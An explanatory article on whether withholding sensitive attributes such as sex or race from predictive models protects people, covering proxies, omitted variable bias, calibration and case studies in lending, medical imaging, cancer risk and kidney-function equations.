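# Whether withholding sensitive inputs from AI systems protects people or backfires

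## What does it mean to withhold a sensitive input, and what is it meant to achieve?

Withholding a sensitive input means keeping information from an AI system so that the system cannot act on it or pass it on. The information may be a fact about a person, such as race, sex, health or religion, or knowledge that could help someone do harm. Lenders, employers, hospitals and the developers of language models all withhold inputs, for partly different reasons. The practice is older than machine learning. In 1974, when US lenders regularly denied credit to women, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act made it illegal to consider an applicant's sex. The law was based on the premise, according to MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), that a lender with no information about gender could not discriminate by it.

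A lender today might follow the rule by deleting the "sex" column from its records of past loans before using them to train a model that predicts which new applicants will default.

In November 2019, an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs's new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The bank replied that it did not consider gender. MIT Technology Review suggested that this omission was probably the problem, since a model trained on a history of women getting less credit can learn the pattern from other variables. The New York State Department of Financial Services then analysed nearly 400,000 New York applications. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The report also notes that women and minorities in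 the US still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men. Both findings can be true because the first compares similar applicants and the second compares whole groups.

### The terms, in one table of applicants

This section defines its terms using an invented example of a lender with 200 borrowers. The lender knows only each borrower's sex and whether their credit history is short or long. It lent to all 200 and recorded who defaulted.

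| Borrowers | Number | Defaults | Default rate | Risk without sex as an input | Risk with sex as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, short history | 60 | 6 | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Women, long history | 40 | 2 | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Men, short history | 40 | 6 | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Men, long history | 60 | 6 | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Sex is the *sensitive attribute*, a fact about a person that law or ethics treats with special care. Credit history is a *proxy* for it, an input or combination of inputs that predicts the attribute. Someone who guesses "woman" for every short history and "man" for every long one will be right 120 times out of 200, compared with about 100 for coin tosses. Predicting a withheld attribute from a proxy is called *recovery*. *Use* is a change in the model's output caused by an attribute that the model was given or has recovered. A model's inputs can allow recovery even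 if the model doesn't use the attribute.

A *blind model* is one that the lender trains and runs without the sensitive attribute, a policy researchers call "fairness through unawareness". An *aware model* receives the attribute as an input. The blind model here can at best assign each applicant the default rate of everyone with the same length of history, 12% or 8%. The aware model can assign a separate rate to each row.

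The lender now approves new applicants with the same profile whenever their predicted risk is 10% or lower. Under the blind model, 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men get a loan. The *selection gap* is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision, so here it is 20 percentage points in the men's favour. Under the aware model, all 100 women and 60 of the men get a loan, so the gap is 40 points in the women's favour. Deleting the column therefore halves the gap, and its only effect on decisions is to deny loans to 60 women whose risk was within the lender's limit.

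A model is *calibrated* for each group if, for example, about 10% of the people in that group who are given a 10% risk have the outcome. The aware model is calibrated for both women and men. It assigns a 10% risk to 60 women and 60 men, and six of those women and six of those men default. The blind model is right on average, but among the people it gives a 12% risk, 10% of the women and 15% of the men default.

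Something similar happens with real loans. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform whose underwriting model excludes race and gender. They could not get the platform's own risk scores, so they trained a model on the same inputs. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender, which they had to estimate largely from names, made predicted default rates match actual ones for every group. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The chance that the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter rose from 66.5% to 66.7%, so a lender that looked only at that number would miss how excluding race and gender had skewed the risk estimates.

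Calibration also has limits, because a lender can ignore informative facts about its applicants and still produce calibrated scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) compares this to redlining, the now illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, largely because of their racial make-up, regardless of each applicant's creditworthiness.

All these figures also depend on defaults having been recorded accurately. Suppose the lender's staff recorded a default whenever a woman paid a week late, but let men who did the same catch up without recording one. If four of the women's eight recorded defaults were late payments like these, their true default rate is 4%, and even the aware model overstates their risk. This is *label bias*, where the recorded outcome misstates what one wants to predict, and does so differently for different groups. Deleting the sex column would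 not correct the records, and checking calibration would not reveal the problem because, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out, such measures assume that the labels are true.

US hospitals used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for future illness. Black patients incurred lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so their scores understated how ill they were. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of course notes from Stanford's MS&E 125, retraining the algorithm to predict a measure of illness cut the disparity at the enrolment threshold by about 84%. The improvement came from changing the predicted outcome, not from withholding an input.

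### Four aims that people run together

The most familiar aim is to treat like cases alike, or, in the wording of *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), to give similar individuals similar predictions regardless of group. In the simplest sense, the lender succeeds if changing only the sex on an applicant's form leaves the decision the same. A blind model always passes this test because it doesn't receive the applicant's sex. But "alike" can also mean alike in risk. In the table, a woman with a short history and a man with a long one are equally likely to default, yet the blind model approves only the man. Coots and colleagues draw the same distinction between blind decisions and similar prices for similarly creditworthy people. They also explain that the usual audit, a regression that adjusts for everything a blind model receives, should show no effect of sex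 even if the model misjudges women's risk. The Apple Card investigators relied on regression too, so their result is reassuring mainly about applicants who look alike on paper.

A stricter version requires that the model's internal logic not depend on group membership, even indirectly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test in which a second model is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from explanations of the first model's decisions. The first model fails if the second predicts better than chance. This standard is hard to meet, and credit history alone would cause the blind model in the table to fail it.

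Another aim is to narrow gaps in outcomes, such as selection rates, prices or credit limits. US employment guidelines offer a rough benchmark, the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Neither model in the table meets it. Equal rates can also coexist with very unequal treatment. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The careless hires then perform worse, and their group acquires a bad track record. Whether deleting an attribute narrows a gap depends on which group its use favoured, which in the table was women.

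US law has separate terms for these two kinds of failure. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without sufficient justification. In lending, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification, according to Coots and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the federal consumer-finance regulator finalised a rule in April 2026 ending its own use of disparate impact under the credit law.

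Withholding an input can also be meant to keep a personal fact private. The lender succeeds at this if nobody who lacks a right to the fact can learn it from stored files or the system's output. Deleting a column from the training file does little for privacy if application forms in another database still record the fact. Even if every copy is deleted, other fields may still hint at it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the other fields in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. Their best models scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with age and marital status helping most. The privacy leak looks modest, though the paper treats it as serious. A score of 0.65 is too weak to establish any one customer's gender with confidence, but it could be enough to skew decisions on average across thousands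 of people.

The remaining aim is to prevent misuse. A loan officer who cannot look up an applicant's religion cannot use it against them, and a developer may leave dangerous technical material out of a language model's training data for a similar reason. The withholding succeeds if someone who wants to do harm can do no more with the system than without it. Selection gaps and calibration are irrelevant to this. Unlike the two fairness aims, privacy and preventing misuse also involve an opponent. A blind credit model may pick up sex as a by-product of predicting defaults, but a thief or saboteur will deliberately search for whatever the deletion left behind.

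### Where the withholding happens

The lender could have withheld applicants' sex at several points. The earliest is collection, where it never asks. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use, describes separate US rules against asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, and against considering them in the credit decision. The rule against asking has exceptions, such as a lender's test of its own compliance, or an optional "Ms." or "Mr." on the form.

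A lender that does have the information can remove it before training and keep a copy for checking results. Or it can train with the column included and withhold it only when making decisions, for instance by entering the same value for every applicant. A language model's input is usually prose, so the equivalent of deleting a column is *redaction*, which means removing names and other explicit identifiers from a text before the model processes it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of leaving gender and ethnicity out of résumés. Redaction is less clear-cut than deleting a column, because a résumé without a name may still mention a women's college or maternity leave.

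What withholding can achieve depends on when it happens. Only withholding at collection protects an applicant's sex from someone who steals the lender's files. But a lender that never asked about sex has to guess it to compute its own selection gap or check calibration by sex. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited had to estimate gender from first names for this purpose. If the lender collects sex and removes the column later, it gives up some privacy but can still check whether the removal worked.

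### The case for withholding, and the doubt

The first argument for blindness is that it requires little. It needs no agreed definition of fairness, causal theory or statistician, whereas most rival measures of fairness require someone to choose a metric and defend the choice. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls it "extremely simple to guarantee", and according to Stanford MS&E 125, checking it only takes a look at the feature list. A lender can also document which attributes it excluded, giving a regulator a clear audit trail, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* lists as a benefit.

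Withholding sex from a model also stops it from penalising women explicitly for their sex, as lenders once did openly. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, credit managers before the 1974 law relied on their own judgement, which often included false assumptions about women's ability to handle money, and women typically needed a male co-signer. Allowing models to use sensitive attributes only for good purposes would require checking why each model used them. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst told MIT Technology Review that allowing such uses would let bad actors include race and gender and discriminate "in a way that's very hard to police".

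The argument for withholding is even stronger on privacy, at least when the data is never collected. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, writes in its guidance *Start with security* that "No one can steal what you don't have." It cites its complaint against RockYou, a company that asked people for their email passwords at registration without needing them and stored them in readable text. Not asking for the passwords would have removed the risk entirely, which no later safeguard can promise to do.

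Some researchers still support blindness as a fairness measure. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue that it can reduce discrimination, although machine-learning researchers have long considered it insufficient.

Withholding a sensitive input may not achieve most of its aims, because those aims concern the system's outputs, while all of these guarantees except the one about theft concern its list of inputs. Deleting the sensitive input may change little if other inputs carry the same information, and it brings back any error that the input was correcting. *Classification* calls the practice potentially "ineffective and even harmful".

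Demonstrations of the harm need careful interpretation, though. In a simulation by Stanford MS&E 125, the gap between two groups' average predictions grew from 10.5 to 14.7 percentage points when the model lacked the protected attribute and relied on a proxy. But that model also lacked the variable representing people's actual ability to repay, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the missing attribute.

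The effect of removing a sensitive attribute varies across real-world decisions. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) covers four policy settings. Removing the attribute reduced disparities somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, though the student predictions became moderately less precise. It changed nothing in housing safety. In a programme for inmates' mental health, removing race made the models somewhat less fair on average. A lender planning to remove a sensitive attribute from its own data has no obvious way to tell in advance which of these results it will get.

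## How does a model recover what it was not told?

The effect of deleting an attribute depends partly on how well the other inputs predict it. In the invented table of 200 borrowers, credit history predicted sex correctly for only 120. But a real application form may have dozens of fields, which together can predict sex well even if each one predicts it poorly.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants belong to a religious minority, and the form doesn't ask about religion. The odds that a random applicant is a member are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose the form also contains five clues, such as a postcode or a school, each three times as common among members as among everyone else. Under Bayes' rule, each clue an applicant shows multiplies the odds by three, provided the clues are independent.

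| Clues found | Odds of membership | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 87% |
| 4 | 20.25 | 95% |
| 5 | 60.75 | 98% |

With one clue, "not a member" is still the better guess. With five, it is almost certainly wrong.

If each clue turns up in 60% of members and 20% of other applicants, though, only about 8% of members have all five. Each missing clue halves the odds of membership, so an applicant with two of the five has a 22% chance of being a member, roughly the same as before the clues were considered. The form reveals almost nothing about that applicant, even though it can give away someone with more clues. Guessing "member" whenever at least three clues are present will correctly identify 68% of members and mislabel 6% of everyone else.

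Clues are independent here if, among members, showing one makes the others no more likely, and the same is true among non-members. Real clues usually overlap, which slows the rise in the odds but doesn't necessarily stop it. Most children go to school near home, for example, so a model that has the postcode learns little from the school. If the other four clues merely repeated the postcode, the odds would stay at 0.75. If each of those four were still 1.5 times as common among members as among non-members once the earlier clues were known, the odds would reach about 3.8, a probability of 79%.

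### Why training moves weight onto proxies

A credit model's task is to predict defaults, so it isn't obvious why it would piece together anyone's religion or sex. For a linear model, the algebra gives an exact answer. Suppose the outcome Y depends on an ordinary input X and a sensitive attribute A:

Y = bX + cA + e

Here b and c are the true effects, and e is everything else, unrelated to X and A. Measuring each variable from its average removes the constant. Let d be the slope of A on X, meaning how much A changes on average when X rises by one unit. Then A = dX + r, where r is the part of A that is uncorrelated with X. Substituting this for A gives:

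Y = bX + c(dX + r) + e = (b + cd)X + (cr + e)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so a regression on X alone will give X a coefficient of b + cd instead of b. Statisticians call the extra cd *omitted variable bias*.

The 200 borrowers fit this formula exactly. A short history adds 5 percentage points to the default rate for both sexes, so b is 5, and being a man adds another 5, so c is 5. Men are 40% of the borrowers with short histories and 60% of those with long ones, so d is −0.2. The formula gives 5 − 1 = 4 points, the difference between the blind model's two predictions, 12% and 8%.

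This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender deletes the sex column but starts training from the correct weight of 5 points. With the average held at 10%, the model predicts 12.5% for short histories and 7.5% for long ones, while the records show 12% and 8%. Training reduces prediction errors, so it lowers the weight to 4 points, where both errors disappear.

The blind model also makes the same predictions as the aware model would if each borrower's sex were replaced with a guess. A woman with a long history has a baseline risk of 5%, and being a man adds 5 points. Because 60% of people with long histories are men, the blind model in effect adds 60% of those 5 points and predicts 8%. Similarly, a linear regression with many inputs behaves as if the missing column had been filled in with the best linear guess from the other columns.

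A model can even give weight to an input that has no effect of its own. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women buy shaving foam, men's risk is 5 points higher than women's, and buying foam is related to repayment only through sex. Foam then has no effect of its own (b = 0), but the share of men is 0.6 higher among buyers than among non-buyers (d = 0.6). A model that receives only foam purchases therefore adds 3 points of risk for buying foam. If the lender also gives the model sex, the weight on foam falls to zero.

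The bias is a product, so it is also zero when c is zero, meaning that sex does not help predict the outcome. A model then gains nothing from information about sex, even if its inputs reveal it perfectly. How well a model can recover an attribute depends on how strongly its inputs are associated with that attribute, but whether it uses the attribute also depends on whether the attribute helps predict the outcome.

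### One revealing feature or a combination

Some proxies are single features. The Adult dataset, a standard collection of about 48,000 records for predicting income, has a "relationship" field whose values include "husband" and "wife", so deleting the sex column doesn't hide the sex of most married people. Other proxies are combinations of features. The first name Andrea usually belongs to a man in Italy and a woman in Germany, so predicting the sex of someone named Andrea takes both the name and the country.

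Lenders commonly look for single proxies by checking how strongly each input correlates with the sensitive attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) shows that this check can miss an input that reveals group membership only within a narrow range of values. The paper instead tests for *proxy capacity*, the extent to which someone could recreate a sensitive attribute from an input. The test divides the input's values into ranges, calculates the share of people in each range who belong to the group, and takes the highest share. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one narrow range. The input's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02 because that range contained a small part of the population. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

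The test flags a feature if its highest share passes a threshold. A fixed threshold of 95% would be unfair to small groups. To reach it, a feature would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that is half the population, but by about 614 for a group that is 3%. So Sharma fixes the multiplier and lets the threshold vary with group size. With a multiplier of 19, the threshold for a group that is 20% of the population is 83%.

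At that setting, each of the five clues to religion would pass the test, since each multiplies the odds by only three. Together, the five clues multiply the odds by 243. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers single features and that several harmless-looking ones can jointly reveal a group.

The paper also offers an alternative to deleting a flagged feature, an "adjuster" that adds a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other inputs. It needs the sensitive attribute only during training. Sharma tested it on 2018 California census data, using a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race", which covered about 12% of people overall and 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person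 who earned more than $50,000 above a random person who didn't. One version of the adjuster cut the highest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Random noise strong enough to cut it to 20% removed all the benefit of including education.

However, a flexible enough income model could undo the correction and recover the original education level, because the correction is a fixed function of inputs the model also receives. The adjuster makes education less revealing on its own, but it doesn't remove information from the inputs as a whole. Noise does remove information, which may be part of why it reduces accuracy more.

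### Recovery is not yet use

A bank that knows applicants' postcodes can often work out their race, but that doesn't show whether race affects its decisions. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate the difference with a bank that serves two mostly white and two mostly Black postcodes. If the bank refuses everyone from the mostly Black postcodes, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. If it accepts only applicants from one mostly white and one mostly Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, its decisions depend on postcode but not on race.

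A more devious bank could hide its discrimination. In the white postcodes it accepts people who are keen to borrow and refuses those who aren't, and in the Black postcodes it does the opposite. If half of each group is keen, both groups have the same approval rate, so an audit of outcomes by race finds no disparity, even though the bank has refused every Black applicant who was keen to borrow.

To catch such cases, Datta and colleagues look inside the model. By their definition, a model has *proxy use* of an attribute if some intermediate result in its calculation meets two conditions: it is closely associated with the attribute, and it has a causal influence on the final output. They measure the association between an intermediate result X and an attribute Z as

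1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The score is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It has to run in both directions because a full postcode may predict race even when the model only calculates whether the postcode is suburban. To measure influence, they replace a person's intermediate result with that of a random other person and find how often the decision changes. An analyst sets a minimum for both measures, and a human then judges whether each proxy the method finds is acceptable, since a lender may have a legitimate reason to use one.

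It can be proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs satisfies four reasonable requirements at once, one of which is to treat an attribute and a perfect substitute for it alike. This is a strong reason to inspect how the model calculates its outputs, though outside auditors often can't.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on decision trees, models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. When they deleted sex from the Adult data, the first question in the resulting tree was about relationship status. In a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people, an expert's lending rules had explicitly denied credit to unemployed, unmarried women, yet a tree trained without the gender column had an association with gender of only 0.005. Its first question, about joblessness, scored 0.020, and a lender could defend that question as relevant to repayment. With so few people,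 this is only an illustration, but a model trained without a column doesn't always contain a strong substitute for it.

The method's main weakness is that it examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many expressions that each have a little influence but together have a large effect. Neural networks often spread information this way.

### What scans reveal about race

Radiologists have generally assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. For Black patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a different dataset from their training data. They also worked on chest CT scans (up to 0.96) and, less well, on mammograms (0.81).

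The researchers then tested whether some obvious difference between patients explained this.

| What the race model had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with bone-density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |

Models trained on images from one hospital or one type of scanner still recovered patients' race. So did models trained on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, models given a ninth of the image did almost as well as those given all of it.

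These tests show that none of the suspected differences is enough by itself. They are weaker evidence against many small differences combined, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that such a combination could be partly responsible. Training on data with diseases equally distributed also gave a lower AUC of 0.75, which suggests that disease may contribute.

Later work mostly points towards such a mixture. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. A model could still predict race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77, so part of the signal doesn't depend on recognisable anatomical shapes. In a review of earlier findings in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) list technical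 settings such as the X-ray's viewing angle among the major contributors to the signal. *RadDiff* (2026), which used a network trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences between the images.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest experiment. It used heart ultrasound, where race was much harder to predict, with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. The researchers then varied how closely race was correlated with sex in the training data. When the sexes were balanced across racial groups, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose to about 0.85 as the training set approached one in which every white patient was a man and every other patient a woman. That is roughly how well the network could predict sex, so it had apparently learned to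 recognise sex and use it as a proxy for race. None of this fully explains the AUC of 0.97 on chest X-rays, but a combination of clues now seems more plausible than a single hidden marker.

Models can also recover withheld information from data other than images. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and language models can infer personal traits from CVs and chat messages.

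Whether diagnostic models use race is a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that they appear to, citing earlier studies that found unequal accuracy across racial groups. Researchers commonly test for this by freezing a network trained to detect disease, then training a new final layer to predict race from the features the network has learned. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied this test to models for chest X-rays, eyes and skin, found information about age, race and sex in all of them, and linked it to gaps in fairness. But as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the test shows only that the information is present, because the new layer can weight the features differently from the layer that makes the diagnosis.

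In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 X-rays to measure separately whether a network encodes a patient characteristic and whether a disease classifier uses it. They took the list of numbers the network uses to represent each image, subtracted the part that the characteristic could linearly predict, and retrained the classifier on what was left. A large drop in accuracy would mean the classifier had relied on that characteristic.

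| Characteristic | How well the image reveals it (AUC) | Diagnostic AUC lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of these to recover, but it mattered most because it often accompanies the conditions the classifier had to find. Across 24 characteristics, how strongly a characteristic was associated with the diagnosis explained about half the variation in how much accuracy fell, and how recoverable it was explained almost none of the rest. This is roughly what the formula for omitted variable bias predicts when c is small and d is large.

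The result shows that a high recovery score is poor evidence that a diagnostic model uses race, but it doesn't show that diagnostic models in general ignore race. The method removes only linear traces, and a more flexible model could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. The networks were also frozen, whereas developers commonly train them further before deployment. Accuracy differed across four racial groups by an average of 0.071 in the models tested, and removing the linear traces of race left the gap at 0.070.

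### What it costs to delete the proxies too

If credit history reveals sex, the lender could delete credit history too. In the invented table, that leaves nothing to tell borrowers apart, so everyone is assigned the average risk of 10%. The lender then approves every applicant, including men with short histories, whose risk is 15%, and cannot offer better terms to women with long histories, whose risk is 5%. The blind model's weight on a short history was 4 points, which is the real effect of 5 points less a 1-point distortion from sex. Deleting credit history removes the distortion, but it also removes the much larger effect that made the input useful.

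Most proxies carry information about both a protected trait and the outcome being predicted. Length of credit history, for example, is related to both age and repayment, and Sharma suggests that a lender could sometimes cap such a value instead of discarding it. Credit scores also differ between demographic groups, but lenders generally regard them as acceptable inputs. Datta and colleagues expect that, with enough inputs, the full set will predict membership in any protected group. Banning every input that helps to predict membership "would rule out most machine learnt models."

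Removing education, a proxy for race, from the California income model lowered AUC by only 0.009, probably in part because inputs such as occupation carry some of the same information. Those inputs may also preserve education's connection with race, so a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the model can no longer recover race. A developer who keeps deleting inputs until recovery fails will also delete the substitutes for the useful information.

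Careful cropping can sometimes remove some of the sensitive information in an image with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, then measured how much race information it had picked up. On X-rays from a different hospital system, blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs gave 0.593 for race and 0.738 for diagnosis. However, cropping didn't reduce race recovery at all on X-rays from the dataset used for training.

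Removing proxies can also widen the accuracy gap it was meant to close. When Kim and colleagues removed traces of heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from the X-ray representations, the difference in accuracy between racial groups grew from 0.071 to 0.079. The classifier had been using those traces to diagnose patients, and removing them lowered its accuracy more for some groups than for others.

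## When does removing the attribute make predictions worse, and for whom?

Removing an attribute makes predictions worse when people who look identical on the remaining inputs have different risks depending on their group. A blind model has to give all of them the same number, and the best it can do is their average. Suppose that among people with a given set of inputs, a share w belongs to group 1 and has risk p₁, while the rest belong to group 2 and have risk p₂. The blind model's best prediction p, and its error for each group, are:

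p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂

p − p₁ = (1 − w)(p₂ − p₁)

p − p₂ = −w(p₂ − p₁)

The blind model overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for the other, and the error is larger for whichever group is rarer among people with the same inputs. Among the invented lender's borrowers with short histories, 60% are women. The blind model predicts a 12% risk for all of these borrowers, which is 2 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. If the two groups had equal risk, removing sex from the inputs would not reduce accuracy.

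Reid and O'Callaghan's *Ignorance isn't bliss* gives a hiring example using synthetic data, in which women made up about a third of applicants and tended to have less experience than equally suitable men. A model that received gender compensated by scoring men lower than women with the same experience, and women made up 27% of the people it selected. When retrained without gender, the model could no longer tell a suitable woman from a less suitable man. Women's share of those selected fell to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%.

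One real example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who detained everyone with a seven and released everyone with a five would detain women who were no riskier than the men released. However, "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police are less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct, part of the difference is label bias, and a score that took sex into account would pass that bias on.

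An inaccurate prediction also doesn't always harm the person it describes. An inflated risk score can keep a defendant in jail, but a patient whose cancer risk is overestimated might get a useful scan. Most of the evidence on who benefits and who is harmed comes from medicine, where hospitals have been removing race from their formulas for several years.

### When family history predicts cancer in only one group

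An input can reveal more about one group than another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, of whom 69% were Black and the rest white. Most had enrolled at community health centres in 12 southeastern US states. The researchers built two models of ten-year colorectal cancer risk, using age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One model left out race, while the other included it and could weight family history differently for Black and white participants.

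The table shows each model's estimated odds of cancer, relative to a white participant with no known family history and otherwise identical inputs.

| Participant | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

A family history raised white participants' odds by 80% and barely changed Black participants' odds. The blind model averaged the two effects and applied a 26% increase to everyone with a family history. Overall, it understated Black participants' risk and overstated white participants' risk. Black people made up 66.1% of the half it ranked as highest-risk, compared with 74.4% under the aware model. If doctors had used the blind model to decide whom to screen, fewer Black patients would have qualified.

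Yet adding race to the model raised AUC for Black participants just from 0.608 to 0.611, and both values are only modestly better than chance. AUC within a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's members against each other, and raising every Black participant's odds by the same 38% leaves that ranking unchanged.

Zink and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to poorer records. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they had more cancer. This explanation is less certain than the pattern itself. If Black participants really had a family history as often as white participants, and it raised their risk as much, about 2.7% of those with no known history would have an unreported one. That would raise the group's average odds by about 2%, far less than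 38%, and a reported history would keep most of its predictive value. Either the errors in the records are much larger than this, including many mistaken reports of a family history, or something else is involved. Zink and colleagues also say that differences in screening, access to care and environment probably contribute to the 38%.

The model that includes race predicts better whatever the cause, but the cause determines whether better family histories could replace race. If hidden family histories were the whole problem, doctors could take better histories and would no longer need race. But the model without race would still underestimate Black patients' risk, even with better histories, if most of the difference comes from elsewhere.

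### Kidney function, with and without race

Kidney specialists removed race from their main formula for estimating kidney function in 2021. Measuring how fast kidneys filter blood requires injecting a substance and tracking how quickly it clears, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. At the same creatinine level, Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average than other participants, so a widely used 2009 equation raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) calls the usual explanation, that Black Americans have more muscle, a conjecture.

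The adjustment could change a diagnosis. A result below 60 that lasts for months generally indicates chronic kidney disease. A blood test that gave a white patient an estimate of 55 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex about 64. Critics argued that these higher estimates delayed Black patients' treatment. ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021) reported that in 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations told all laboratories to remove the race modifier immediately.

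A laboratory could do this in two ways. It could keep the 2009 equation and give everyone the non-Black result, or it could use a new equation that researchers had refitted to the data without race. These are the median errors against measured kidney function, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
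| 2009, Black adjustment dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The critics were right that the old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were. But dropping the race adjustment made them look sicker than they were, and by a larger margin. Refitting the equation without race halved that error but introduced a new one for all other patients, as expected from the formula for blind models.

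These small shifts moved many people across diagnostic thresholds. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that dropping the adjustment would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having the disease, raising its prevalence among them from 5.8% to 10.4%. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023) objects that people who cite a gain of about a million Black patients ignore ten million others who might lose access to treatment. But these two totals can't describe the same change. Dropping the adjustment doesn't change non-Black patients' results, so they could lose a diagnosis only if the equation were refitted. Refitting adds fewer Black patients than dropping the adjustment does.

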